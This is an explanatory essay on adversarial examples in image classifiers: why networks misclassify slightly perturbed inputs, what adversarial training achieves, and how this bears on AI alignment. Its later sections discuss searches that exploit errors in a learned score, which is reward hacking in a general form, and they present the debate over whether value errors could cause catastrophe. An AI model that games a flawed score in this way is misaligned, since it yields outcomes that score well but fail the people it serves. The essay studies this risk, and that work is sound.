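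Errors can therefore be common at moderate distances from both kinds of input, but they are of different kinds. More than half of the Squiggles network's mistakes are on curves very close to the true boundary, so the misclassified curve nearest to a given one may well be a hard case. On the spheres there are no hard cases, because every point is exactly 0.3 from the other sphere. By the standard of distance, all the errors there are blatant. (The comparison with human vision breaks down, since nobody can see a point in 500 dimensions. Kindermans and Staats object that a change to such a point can't be imperceptible in the way that a change to a picture can.)

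### Had the network learned the concept?

Off-manifold inputs can't explain the errors on the spheres, because the misclassified points lie on the manifold. These points are also as likely as any others, and their distance from the centre determines the right answer.

One could still say that the network has the concept because it almost never misclassifies the inputs it will actually receive. An error rate of 10⁻²⁰ is far below that of any person at any task, and we don't usually require perfection before saying that someone has a concept.

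Gilmer and colleagues disagree, arguing that the network can be extremely accurate while misunderstanding the task, because it adds up the wrong numbers and still gets the right answer. They calculate that with 2,000-dimensional inputs, a network of this kind could ignore 62% of the coordinates and still have an error rate of about 10⁻¹⁴. A network that ignores most of a point's coordinates isn't measuring the point's distance from the centre, even if its answers are nearly always right.

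Even on the manifold, the set of inputs that the network assigns to the concept differs from the true set. But the difference is one of degree, because the network had learned the right form of rule, a sum of squares, with inaccurate weights. Training it on 50 million points instead of a million brought all 500 weights within the correct range. It is more natural to say that the network trained on a million points had learned an approximation of the true concept than that it had learned an alien concept.

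However, more training doesn't always improve the approximation. When Gilmer and colleagues started the network from a perfect set of weights and kept training it, its average loss fell, but adversarial errors appeared within 1,000 steps. Becoming more confident on typical points can lower a network's average loss even if it gets rare points wrong as a result.

### Rendered objects and artificial faces

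Other researchers have used known processes to make images that are more realistic than curves and spheres. Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, used computer graphics to make about half a million pictures of three-dimensional objects in 11 categories. Ten numbers describe the camera, and 11 describe each of up to four lights. Their attack tries variations of the camera or light settings and concentrates on those that come closest to producing an error, without using the network's gradient.

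For a ResNet-18, the attack found an error near 71% of the correctly classified pictures by changing the camera settings by an average of 1.83% of their range. Changing the lights instead found errors near 42%. Both rates are far higher than on Squiggles, but this network classified only 75% of new pictures correctly before any attack, so it isn't surprising that many pictures have errors nearby.

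Madan and colleagues also trained very accurate networks on a simple task with two box-shaped classes. In 20 and 100 dimensions, the attack succeeded from nearly every point until the training set was very large, and in 500 dimensions even 10 million training points weren't enough to prevent this. The amount of data was only one factor. When they retrained a robust network from new random starting weights in the 20-dimensional task, the attack's success rate rose from about 14% to 99%.

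Richardson and Weiss (2020), in *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples*, tested more directly whether missing evidence explains networks' errors. They fitted a statistical model to each class of face photographs, such as smiling and not smiling, and drew new faces from the models, which were slightly blurred but realistic. Because they knew the formula for each class, they could calculate which class was more probable for any image. The models allow for a little noise, so this includes images off the manifold. The best possible classifier always picks the more probable class.

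When both classes had the same amount of noise, this ideal classifier was robust. To change its answer about whether a face was smiling, an attacker had to make an average change of 3.14, which visibly altered the face. An average change of only 0.86 was enough to fool a convolutional network, the usual kind for images, and training on up to a million faces made no significant difference. Fooling a support vector machine that compares images with training examples took 2.23, though it was trained on the same faces as the network. The data therefore contained enough evidence to learn a fairly robust classifier, but the network did not learn one. This counts against the no-evidence version of the reply as a complete explanation, at least where images vary slightly in every direction.

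Richardson and Weiss also made a version of the data in which each class includes a rare kind of image with much more noise. In this version, an average change of 0.9, too small for people to notice, was enough to change the ideal classifier's answer from "male" to "female". The new answer is correct under the process that generated the images, though a viewer would still see the same face. Even researchers who know the distribution exactly may therefore have to choose between the class that is most probable under it and the class that people see.

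### What carries over to photographs

The theorem about spheres doesn't apply directly to natural images, because they vary much more in some directions than in others. For the handwritten digits in MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of the digits but lay at an average distance of 6.59 from a digit. A real network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of only 1.3. These errors were much closer than the network's error rate required, so robustness on MNIST could improve a great deal without higher accuracy.

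The geometry does apply to photographs with random noise, because the noise has a known distribution and varies equally in every direction. Suppose a network misclassifies 1% of the noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 photograph when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. If the boundary of the error region is flat, Ford and colleagues' formula puts the nearest error 0.23 from the photograph, while the noisy copies are about 5.5 away. That error can only be farther away if the network is more accurate on noisy pictures.

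Learning to handle noise is much harder with photographs than with curves. When Ford and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 with noise of standard deviation 0.15, it labelled 99.9% of the noisy training images correctly but only 77.5% of noisy test images. The noise training made it only moderately more resistant to adversarial attacks. The Squiggles program could supply a new curve for every training step. A network trained on a fixed collection of photographs can fit their noisy copies without learning to handle noise in new ones.

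Kindermans and Staats expect that networks trained on a larger and more carefully labelled ImageNet would still be vulnerable to adversarial attack, though noise training would help somewhat more than it does now. Many photographs show more than one object, so their labels are less clear than those in Squiggles.

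## Does training off the manifold bring a classifier's concept closer to the human one?

If classifiers make errors off the manifold only because they had no labelled examples there, adding such examples should remove the errors. On Squiggles, adding noisy copies of the training curves removed most of the errors. For photographs, the main method is adversarial training, which finds the extra examples by attacking the network during training.

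### What adversarial training supplies

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss on the training images small. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the average worst-case loss small:

min E[ max L(f(x + δ), y) ].

The minimum is over the weights of the network f, the average E is over training images x with labels y, and the maximum is over every change δ that shifts each colour value by at most the limit. Nobody can compute this maximum exactly for a large network. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* describes how the leading CIFAR-10 networks approximate it.

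1. Add a small random change to a training image.
2. Compute how the loss depends on each colour value, and move every value by 2/255 in the direction that raises the loss.
3. If any value is now more than 8/255 from the original, move it back to that limit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been ten moves.
5. Adjust the weights to lower the loss on the altered image, keeping the original label.

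The ten moves make each training step about nine times as expensive as an ordinary one.

The linear example, where the score was x₁ + a·x₂ and ordinary training never changed a, shows why this helps. An attacker who can move the point (1, 0) by a distance ε can reduce its score to

1 − ε√(1 + a²).

With ε = 0.1, this worst score is 0 when a is 9.95 and 0.9 when a is 0. The loss now depends on a, so training reduces a and the boundary turns away from the manifold.

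However, adversarial training adds no new human judgements, because each altered image keeps the label of its original. On CIFAR-10, it therefore provides evidence only about the space within 8/255 of the training images.

### How much of the error it removes

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests published networks with a standard set of four attacks called AutoAttack. These are some of its CIFAR-10 results for changes of up to 8/255, as of April 2026.

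| Network | Unaltered images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| With 50 million generated images, 2023 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| With 300 million generated images, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The last of these still leads. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) also lists it first. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) puts a modified version of the same network ahead with 75.28%, but RobustBench reports that a further attack reduces that version to 73.10%.

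Scores are lower on harder tasks. Bunzel reports that the adversarially trained networks on the leaderboard average 32.12% on CIFAR-100 and 46.69% on ImageNet, where the limit is only 4/255.

Making a network robust also lowers its accuracy on unaltered photographs. The table makes this drop look small because its ordinary network is weak; the best ordinary networks score 99.5% on CIFAR-10. When Bunzel compared robust and ordinary networks of the same design, the robust ones were less accurate by an average of 7.92 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 13.96 on CIFAR-100 and 8.52 on ImageNet. So on natural images, where the human concept is least in doubt, adversarial training usually moves a network's answers slightly further from that concept.

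### The images that still fool the best network

The leading network got 2,629 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images wrong under attack. For *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, three members of the research team labelled the altered versions of those 2,629 images. Their average accuracy was about 64%, roughly 25 percentage points lower than on the unaltered versions.

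The researchers classed an altered image as valid if at least two of the four people labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 images no longer matched their labels. Some of the 727 were just unclear, but in 39% of them the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer. Attacks on an ordinary network hardly ever make people mislabel images this way within the same perturbation limit. If the network and the people both call an altered horse a deer, their concepts agree on that image and the original label no longer applies.

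That leaves 1,902 images that the network misclassified and whose labels still fitted. Without the invalid images, the network's accuracy under attack is 79.49%, and the researchers estimate that an average person's would be 96.46%. The human estimate is rough because it comes from only three people, all on the research team, but the gap is too large for bad labels to explain.

More data of the same kind would close the gap slowly. The researchers trained networks of different sizes on different amounts of generated data and fitted a formula to the results. The formula predicts that accuracy under attack will level off near 90%, and that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times as many as the leading network needed. This long extrapolation assumes current network designs and training methods, but it suggests that missing evidence is only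 part of the problem, since a person needs far fewer than 300 million extra pictures to ignore a faint speckle.

### Perturbations that people can see

If adversarial training brings a network's concepts closer to human ones, then attacks on the trained network should start to affect people too. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, tested this with photographs of animals from nine categories, such as dog, frog and crab. They perturbed the photographs by attacking four versions of the same network. One was trained normally, and the other three were adversarially trained against changes with a Euclidean length of up to 1, 3 and 10 respectively.

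The perturbations had lengths of up to 30. A perturbation of length 30, spread evenly over an image's 150,528 colour values, changes each value by about 20 on a 255-step scale. Two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart, and random noise of length 30 doesn't stop people from recognising the animal. The 119 participants saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of the nine categories. Longer viewing, up to 0.8 seconds, made little difference.

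Perturbations made with the ordinary network had almost no effect on people, even at the full length. When the perturbations were made with the network trained at length 3, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original animal.

That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because someone who saw only a blur and guessed among nine categories would also miss the original animal 89% of the time. A second experiment gives better evidence. Gaziv and colleagues tried to make each animal look like a particular other one, and people chose the intended animal 60% of the time, when guessing would give about 11%. Mixing in part of a real photograph of the intended animal, with the total change limited to the same length, had no such effect, so the attack was a much more efficient way to change which animal people saw.

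The method also worked from other starting points. People chose the intended animal 55% of the time when it started from miscellaneous internet photographs, and 70% of the time when it started from random noise. But many of the pictures made from noise were unconvincing. People had to choose one of nine animals, so they may sometimes have picked the intended one only because the picture looked more like it than like the other eight.

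People still typically needed a perturbation about twice as large as the robust network did for the same effect. The amount of adversarial training also mattered, since the network trained at length 1 produced changes that affected people much less.

These results extend well beyond the region where training supplied labels. The most effective network was trained on changes of length 3, yet following its gradients to length 30 produced animals that people recognised. If adversarial training had only moved the boundary slightly further from each photograph, there would be no particular reason for changes ten times as long to produce a recognisable frog.

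### Why the gradients become recognisable

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, offer an explanation in terms of the manifold. Take a small random change u to a natural image x, and let u_off be the part of it perpendicular to the manifold. They measure how much of a network's response comes from that part:

ρ = E[(f(x + u_off) − f(x))²] / E[(f(x + u) − f(x))²].

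A network with a small ρ is *relatively off-manifold robust*, meaning it responds mainly to changes along the manifold. For very small changes, f(x + u) − f(x) is approximately the gradient multiplied by u, so ρ equals the share of the gradient's squared length that is perpendicular to the manifold. A gradient in a random direction would give a ρ close to 1. When ρ is near zero, the gradient lies almost along the manifold, so following it changes the image in ways that natural images vary. This might lengthen an ear, whereas following an ordinary network's gradient would add speckle.

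It isn't obvious that robust training should have this effect, because the training doesn't distinguish between directions along the manifold and directions off it. Srinivas and colleagues consider a simpler method that adds a penalty on the size of the gradient. The penalty splits into two parts:

λ|∇f|² = λ|∇f_on|² + λ|∇f_off|².

The network can't reduce the slopes of its score along the manifold much without fitting the labels worse, because the score has to change in those directions to separate cats from dogs. It can reduce the slopes off the manifold to zero without losing accuracy, so those should disappear first.

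Their measurements on CIFAR-10 fit this argument. They approximated the manifold with an autoencoder, trained networks to different levels of robustness, and applied random changes of a fixed size to images. Ordinary networks responded more strongly to changes off the manifold than to changes along it. As robust training increased, the response off the manifold fell steadily while the response along it stayed about the same. With still more robust training, the response along the manifold also fell, and accuracy on unaltered images collapsed.

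Srinivas and colleagues distinguish weak, "Bayes-aligned" and excessive robustness. A weakly robust network is accurate but still responds to off-manifold changes. A Bayes-aligned network is accurate and mostly ignores them, while an excessively robust one also ignores changes that matter. They measured how natural a network's gradient looked by how closely it matched the direction in which a diffusion model would change the image to make it more typical of its class. Bayes-aligned networks scored highest. Software made this comparison, so it is indirect evidence about human perception.

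The ideal, or Bayes-optimal, classifier always picks the most probable class. Since no class has any probability off the manifold, Srinivas and colleagues define the ideal classifier there by adding a little noise to the distribution of images. They prove that its gradient lies along what they call the signal manifold, the part of natural variation that carries information about the class. In a picture of a bird, this would be the bird and not the sky, as long as the sky gives no hint about the class. They also tested a robust network on handwritten digits with an irrelevant letter "A" added to each picture, and it was far less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit.

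The ideal classifier's behavior off the manifold depends on the noise. Richardson and Weiss used artificial faces to show that even an ideal classifier can be fragile when the strength of the noise differs between images. So even with the theorem, we still need an assumption about images the world never produces. Srinivas and colleagues also say they have no rigorous proof that robust training leads to off-manifold robustness in real networks.

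The reverse also seems to be true. Geyer et al. (2023), in *On the Relationship Between Data Manifolds and Adversarial Examples*, made a network more resistant to gradient-based attacks by aligning its gradients with a chosen set of the directions in which the data vary most.

### Everything that a network accepts

An attack searches near one image for an input that the network misclassifies. A broader way to compare the network's concepts with human ones is to collect inputs that the network treats as alike and check whether people do too.

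Feather and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, used "metamers", which are artificial inputs adjusted until they produce nearly the same activity in one layer of a network as a natural input does. People usually couldn't recognise metamers from the late layers of standard networks. Other networks tended not to either, so much of what each network ignores is specific to that network. According to *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025), which summarises the experiments, adversarial training made metamers more recognisable than any other method tried, but didn't close the gap with people.

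Salvatore and colleagues call the set of inputs that a network confidently assigns to a class its *perceptual manifold* for that class. On CIFAR-10, it is

{x : p(c | x) ≥ 0.9},

where p(c | x) is the probability that the network gives to class c. They collect up to a million images from this set by starting from random static and repeatedly moving in the direction that raises log p(c | x) fastest.

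They estimate the dimension of the sample with the same two methods that they used for photographs. The first, the *participation ratio*, uses the variances λ₁, λ₂, … of the sample along its main directions:

(Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ².

If ten directions have equal variance and the rest have none, this gives 10. The second method uses the distances from each image to its two nearest neighbours. In d dimensions, the chance that the second neighbour is more than μ times as far away as the first is μ⁻ᵈ. The second is more than 10% further away than the first about 39% of the time in 10 dimensions, but less than once in a million in 150 dimensions.

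The participation ratio falls from about 3,060 in an ordinary network to about 250 in the most robust ones, still far above the figure of about 10 for natural photographs. The neighbour method gives at least 150 for the most robust networks. Across 18 networks, those with higher accuracy under attack had lower estimated dimensions, although none had been trained to reduce this number. ImageNet networks followed the same trend. An ordinary one had more than 130,000 dimensions per class out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for the photographs.

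Salvatore and colleagues explain why dimension should matter with a simple geometric model. Suppose a class is a filled ellipsoid with d dimensions, placed at random in a space of D dimensions. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is about

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is an average of the ellipsoid's half-widths. The first term comes from the directions in which the ellipsoid has no width. Two values chosen at random between 0 and 1 differ by a squared amount of 1/6 on average, and each of these D − d directions contributes that much. The second term is the distance left to cover in the ellipsoid's own directions.

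For CIFAR-10, a typical random image would be about 22.6 away from a class with 10 dimensions, but only about 1.4 away from a class with 3,060 dimensions if that class were wide enough for the second term to vanish. On this account, adversarial examples exist because each class fills so much of the space that every image is close to every class.

The measured distances follow the predicted trend. The squared distance from random static to a class was close to zero for the networks with the highest dimensions and about 600 for those with the lowest. The latter is above the model's maximum of D/6, or 512, but the sampling method overestimates the distance because the accepted image it finds is not necessarily the nearest one.

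The sampled images also become more recognisable, though only for some classes. Salvatore and colleagues describe four networks in detail.

| Accuracy under attack | Participation ratio | Classes with recognisable images |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | About 3,060 on average | None |
| 43.21% | From 1,397 (dog) to 3,016 (frog) | None |
| 60.04% | 289 (horse), 307 (dog) | Horse and dog |
| 71.07% | 80 (deer), 133 (dog), 140 (horse) | Deer, dog and horse |

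The network in the second row resists nearly half of all attacks, yet its "dogs" look like noise. A network can therefore be fairly robust without having anything that people would recognise as the concept. In the last two rows, the method turned static into recognisable animals, though Salvatore and colleagues judged this themselves and didn't test it with viewers.

Even the images sampled from the most robust networks had unnatural statistics. Photographs have much more contrast in broad shapes than in fine detail. Images from ordinary networks had about the same contrast at every scale, like static, and those from robust networks fell in between. The main directions in which the sampled images varied matched those of natural images only slightly better than chance.

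### Do the dimensions measure a concept?

A critical review posted on Substack in 2026 argues that two choices in this study strongly bias its results. One is that the study compares everything a network accepts with only the natural photographs that people accept, although the human concept also extends off the manifold. When the reviewer surrounded a recognisable object with strong noise, both methods gave the human set about 250 dimensions.

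This is as high as the participation ratio of the most robust networks, but the match means little because the result must depend on how much noise the reviewer added. Faint noise would hardly have raised the estimate. For example, if noise spread evenly over all 3,072 directions makes up 1% of the variance, a participation ratio of 10 rises only to about 10.2, even though the set now extends in every direction.

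The reviewer's other objection is to the starting images. The reviewer started from images of a single uniform colour instead of static, and got a participation ratio of about 3 and a neighbour estimate of about 13 for a network's class. The reviewer takes this to show that the method can produce almost any number, and doesn't think these two are right either.

The distances help to explain this sensitivity. Random static on CIFAR-10 has a total variance of 3,072/12, or 256, spread evenly over all directions. The sampling method hardly has to change almost any static image before an ordinary network accepts it, so the sample keeps nearly all the dimensions of static. Uniform colours vary in only three ways (red, green and blue), so a sample that stays close to them will have a participation ratio of about 3. With the most robust networks, the squared change is about 600, which is larger than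 the variance of the static, so more of the result comes from the network. The fall from 3,060 to 250 therefore partly reflects how far each image had to move.

The reviewer's measurements are informal. They come from a short post with some code, which the reviewer describes as an early version, not from a systematic study across networks. The low estimate from uniform colours is also compatible with the high one from static, because a set that contains a 13-dimensional part can also contain a 3,060-dimensional part.

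Strictly speaking, all these sets have the same dimension. A network's probabilities change continuously with the pixels, so if it gives an image a probability of 95%, it gives every sufficiently similar image more than 90%. Its perceptual manifold therefore has all 3,072 dimensions, however robust the network is, and so does the set of images that people call cats. The estimates reflect how widely the sampled images spread, which can differ greatly between networks but also depends on how the researchers sample.

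A high dimension also doesn't imply a large volume, as the reviewer points out. Thin tubes running through the whole space could come close to every image while filling hardly any of the space. Similarly, in Salvatore and colleagues' own model, an ellipsoid with 3,060 dimensions but an average half-width of only 1 would be about 21.6 away from a random image, almost as far as one with 10 dimensions. To support their claim that networks accept exponentially more images than people do, they would need to measure volume, which they didn't do. The reviewer suspects that the volumes are large.

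Sample size is another possible source of error. In *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) show that existing measures of dimensionality, including the participation ratio, depend on the number of samples. The problem seems manageable for the CIFAR-10 participation ratios, which levelled off as the sample approached a million images. The CIFAR-10 neighbour estimates and both CLIP estimates kept rising, so Salvatore and colleagues treat them as lower bounds.

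These objections weaken the comparison between networks less than the comparison with people. Salvatore and colleagues sampled every network from the same kind of static, and the order of the networks stayed the same at every sample size. They also got similar distances when they started from photographs, the inputs that matter for adversarial examples. But in the control with CLIP, a string of meaningless letters had as many dimensions as "a photo of a bedroom", which is a reason not to treat the number itself as a measure of how well a network has learned a concept.

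The robust networks rarely reach the 90% confidence threshold on real photographs, so their perceptual manifold for "dog" leaves out most photographs of dogs. It contains only the images they label "dog" most confidently, which may be easier for people to recognise than the full set of images they would label "dog".

### A human concept or a wider margin?

A classifier could resist every attack within 8/255 by copying the label of the nearest training image. This would give it a wide margin without improving its concept of a dog. Shamir and colleagues give a similar account, in which adversarial training deepens the dimples around training images.

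The best robust networks have acquired more than a wider margin. Gaziv and colleagues found that such networks agreed with people on images ten times further from photographs than the training examples were, and Salvatore and colleagues obtained recognisable dogs from static, which is far from any photograph. The wider margin may itself lead to these results. If a network has to ignore every small change that could otherwise alter its answer, the changes it still responds to are mostly ones that also alter what people see. Srinivas and colleagues' measurements support this explanation, though they relied on an approximate manifold.

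Robust networks still fall well short of the human concept. The best one misclassifies about a fifth of the altered CIFAR-10 images whose labels are still valid, and it takes larger changes to alter people's answers than the networks' answers. Further robustness training can also make a network too insensitive to changes, as with the digit classifier of Tramèr and colleagues, which kept its answer after people had changed theirs.

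This result only partly supports the off-manifold reply. The reply correctly predicts that labels near the manifold will remove many errors, and the improvement from 0% to 73.71% is hard to explain if ordinary networks are incapable of learning anything like the human concept. But some of the errors that remain after 300 million extra images must come from how these networks generalise from the examples they have, rather than from a lack of labelled examples. The result also varies by class. The network that turned static into recognisable deer, dogs and horses mostly produced noise for the other classes, so we can't tell from a single robustness score which of its ten concepts have moved closer to ours.

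## Does off-manifold behaviour matter if a system only meets natural inputs?

A program that sorts people's holiday photographs will almost never receive an off-manifold image. If nobody attacks it, its users care mainly about its accuracy on natural photographs, and it doesn't matter that it would label some patch of static a frog. But some systems do have attackers, and even without one, a system can receive unnatural inputs if someone uses its score to search for the best possible input.

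### Sampling and searching

Suppose a furniture company trains a network to predict customers' ratings of a chair from its design. The company could use the network to rate designs drawn by its staff, which resemble the training data. Or it could have a computer adjust a design a little at a time, always in the direction that raises the predicted rating fastest. An attacker uses the same calculation to alter a photograph. Nothing in this calculation keeps the design among chairs that anyone would draw, so if the predicted rating rises steeply off the manifold, the adjustments will move the design off it.

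The predicted rating of a design x is

s(x) = v(x) + e(x),

where v is the true rating and e is the network's error. For typical designs, what matters is how large e usually is. A search looks for a high s, and one way to get a high s is to find a design with a high e.

The damage depends on how the errors are distributed. Suppose the true ratings and the errors are independent, and both follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Out of a million designs, the one with the highest predicted rating will score about 6.9, and about half of that will be error. Its true rating of about 3.4 is still excellent for a chair, though lower than the 4.9 that a perfect network would have found.

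Now suppose that one design in 100,000 also has an odd feature that adds 20 to its predicted rating and nothing to its true one. Someone who looked through 1,000 random designs would have about a 1% chance of seeing one. A search through a million would pick one 99.995% of the time, almost regardless of how good the chair was.

In *Solving adversarial attacks in computer vision as a baby version of general AI alignment*, Stanislav Fort (2024) points out that things in high-dimensional spaces can be both extremely rare and very numerous. For example, a single cat photograph has countless near-copies, but random sampling would never find one. A search that follows a gradient can find rare inputs without relying on chance, which is how Gilmer and colleagues found errors on their spheres that random testing had missed.

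### The dispute over human faces

People have long argued about whether off-manifold behaviour matters for advanced AI, using faces as an example. In 2009 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that human value is fragile because leaving out a single component could make the result worthless. For example, a powerful system that valued pleasant experiences but had no equivalent of boredom might fill the future with one perfect moment, repeated endlessly.

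Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, replies that leaving out a whole component is a large error of a kind that machine learning tends not to make. One could equally call human faces fragile, because a face without a nose doesn't look normal, but generative models trained on photographs almost never leave out the nose. Grace looked at many computer-generated faces and remembers one bad failure, a face made of neon green goo. Children leave out noses when they draw from memory, and in Grace's view people would leave out boredom for the same reason if they tried to write down human values.

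Grace uses d for the distance between the goals people try to give an AI and the goals it learns. Unless training produces a system that only pretends to have the intended goals, she thinks d could be very small, and she expects it to shrink with more data. She also says she can't describe any slight difference in values that would be catastrophic.

Nate Soares, also of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that he would not be impressed until the image that a model rates as most face-like looks human.

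The reply is ambiguous because more than one kind of model could do the rating. In the kind of generator that produced Grace's faces, the most probable code is a list of zeros, which decodes to an ordinary-looking face. But when Salvatore and colleagues made images by raising an ordinary classifier's confidence in a class, the images looked like noise. Their classes didn't include faces, but there is no obvious reason why faces should be an exception.

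Defenders of Grace's argument answered that nobody uses a face generator the way Soares describes. A generator samples from a distribution of faces rather than searching for the highest-scoring one. Sampling and searching can give very different results even when the model is perfect. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads in a row, but its probability is only about 6.5 × 10⁻²³. A sampler would typically produce sequences with about 60 heads and would almost certainly never produce that one. On this view, Soares's test has little to do with how good the generated faces are.

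The rejoinder is that a measure of value is used differently from a face generator. A face generator turns a random code into a typical face, whereas a measure of value assigns a number to a possible outcome so that people can choose outcomes that score well. The equivalent of a face generator would be a program that produces typical outcomes, which wouldn't help anyone who wanted better ones. The fair comparison is therefore with a model used to find the most face-like image, and ordinary classifiers fail at that task.

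Grace's examples are good evidence that learning from data captures features a hand-written list would miss, but they are poor evidence about d in the cases a search would reach. The theorem of Anders and colleagues shows that two scores can agree on every natural input and differ enormously off the manifold, so more data of the same kind could reduce d to nearly nothing on typical cases and leave it large elsewhere. This also suggests why the catastrophic difference that Grace asks about is hard to describe. It could be an outcome that scores very high but has almost nothing to do with human values, rather than a slightly different idea of justice, just as a classifier can give static a very high score for "frog".

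Faces are also unusually easy to check. Anyone can spot a face made of green goo, and generating one does no harm, so developers can find such failures and train the model not to repeat them. But when a plan looks good and turns out badly, they may recognise the failure only afterwards.

### Does anything have to maximise the score?

Grace also argues that useful systems may not maximise anything. Exact maximisation takes too much computation, so every real system falls short of it to some degree. She imagines a household robot made of a huge number of simple rules, such as moving north whenever it is in the hallway. It could tidy a house reliably without searching for strange new ways to do it. She expects customers to avoid systems that pursue an objective so single-mindedly that the side effects outweigh the benefits.

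One commenter on *Ironing Out the Squiggles* notes that companies want AI systems that find brilliant solutions nobody had thought of. A system that never leaves familiar territory can't provide these, so there is also commercial pressure to build systems that do leave it. But from the programmer's point of view, the same kind of search may produce both ingenious solutions and ones that exploit an error in the score.

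Another suggestion is to plan by sampling. A system would use a generative model to sample a typical plan from those that turn out well, instead of searching for the plan with the highest score. This should work if the standard for turning out well is modest. For example, a model trained on a million essays has 100,000 examples from the best tenth, which is plenty of evidence about what such essays are like.

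The same comments include a case where it wouldn't work. Imagine a video game in which random button-pressing gets past the first boss less than once in a googol (10¹⁰⁰) attempts. If a model is trained on a million random attempts, its data will contain no successes. When someone asks it for a successful attempt, it has to extrapolate, and its training error is almost no guide to the result. A perfectly learned distribution would include successful attempts in the right proportion, but a model couldn't learn that part from any feasible number of samples. As the request becomes more extreme, sampling becomes more like a search, with the same risk of moving outside the training data.

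### Penalising unusual inputs

A common remedy is to search for a high score but subtract a penalty for moving away from typical data. The search then maximises

score(x) − λ · distance(x),

where distance(x) is the distance of x from the learned distribution and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Euclidean distance between images would be a poor choice of distance, since Shamir and colleagues' adversarial examples for CIFAR-10 were only about 0.3 from the original photographs. A better choice is −log p(x), where p(x) is the probability density a generative model gives to x. Suppose the data follow a bell curve with a variance of 1 along the manifold and a millionth of that perpendicular to it. Starting from the centre, a step of 0.01 along the manifold raises −log p by 0.00005, while a perpendicular step of the same length raises it by 50.

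With this distance, the penalty also connects sampling to maximising. The option that maximises the penalised score is the most probable one under a distribution proportional to

p(x) · exp(score(x)/λ).

When λ is very large, the second factor is almost constant, so sampling from this distribution is like sampling from typical data. As λ approaches zero, the distribution concentrates on the highest-scoring options.

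Suppose a search uses a model's scores to choose among three essays. One is competent and ordinary, one is excellent but unusual, and one is a string of repeated phrases that the model badly overrates.

| Essay | True quality | Model's score | Distance | Penalised score, λ = 1 | Penalised score, λ = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8 | 8 | 1 | 7 | 5.5 |
| Excellent but unusual | 14 | 14 | 5 | 9 | 1.5 |
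| Repeated phrases | 0 | 20 | 7 | 13 | 2.5 |

The repeated phrases score higher than the ordinary essay at λ = 1 but lower at λ = 2.5. The two scores are equal at λ = 2, where 8 − λ = 20 − 7λ.

The excellent essay doesn't win at any value of λ, because any penalty strong enough to eliminate the repeated phrases also puts the excellent essay behind the ordinary one. If the repeated phrases were at a distance of 12, the excellent essay would win for any λ between about 0.86 and 1.5. So the penalty is most useful when the model places worthless options further from the data than good unusual ones.

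Critics of the remedy think this drawback is serious, because many of the best outcomes would look strange by present standards. A model of surgery trained only on operations from before the 1840s would have penalised general anaesthesia. Supporters reply that developers can retrain the generative model on new results as they come in, so that once-unusual outcomes become typical. That could work, but somebody still has to check that the new results are good before they go into the training data.

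The distance is also learned, so a search can exploit errors in it as well as errors in the score. This problem has already occurred in searches confined to a generative model. ACA stayed on a manifold inside a diffusion model, yet people judged most of its images to be modified.

### Can training remove the errors?

If training could remove the errors, a search would have nothing to exploit and would need no penalty. Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, disagreed in 2018 about whether training could do this. Christiano's research agenda involved training a fairly simple AI assistant to behave as people wanted, using many copies of it to help train a more capable one, and repeating the process. The plan requires each assistant to learn quite reliably what people intend.

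Yudkowsky expected training by gradient descent to leave "weird squiggles" in what a network learns, like those that adversarial examples reveal. He argued that a powerful system would come across them even if nobody attacked it, because any output that achieves a difficult goal is unusual compared with a random one. In a passage that Davis quotes, he predicted that Ian Goodfellow, who helped to discover adversarial examples, would not have found a competitive training method free of such squiggles by the time anyone was trying to build artificial general intelligence. He also didn't think any realistic amount of extra computing power would remove them.

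Christiano's best guess was that a network needs more capacity, and therefore more data, to classify every perturbed image correctly than to classify most of them. He expected adversarial training to work with enough of both. He also thought developers could keep training on the strange inputs that a system actually produced, so those inputs wouldn't stay outside the training data for long.

His plan also did not depend on an exact match with human judgement. He hoped for a system that left a very wide margin around anything that could do irreversible harm. Zhu (2018), in *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, similarly suggests that an assistant could get details of human values wrong as long as it avoided major catastrophes, which people would find easy to recognise. Like a penalty, a wide margin excludes harmless options along with dangerous ones. It also protects less if many small errors combine,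 which is harder to rule out when they share a cause. Zhu lists guarantees about a system's worst behaviour among the agenda's main open problems.

In 2024, Davis cautiously sided with Christiano, mainly because Gaziv and colleagues had found that attacks on adversarially trained networks also changed what people saw. Fort's work from the same year points in a similar direction. His method classifies several blurred and noisy versions of an image at once, and a discussion of his essay observes that searches against this method produce pictures with some overall structure instead of uniform noise. Recognisable structure doesn't rule out remaining errors, however.

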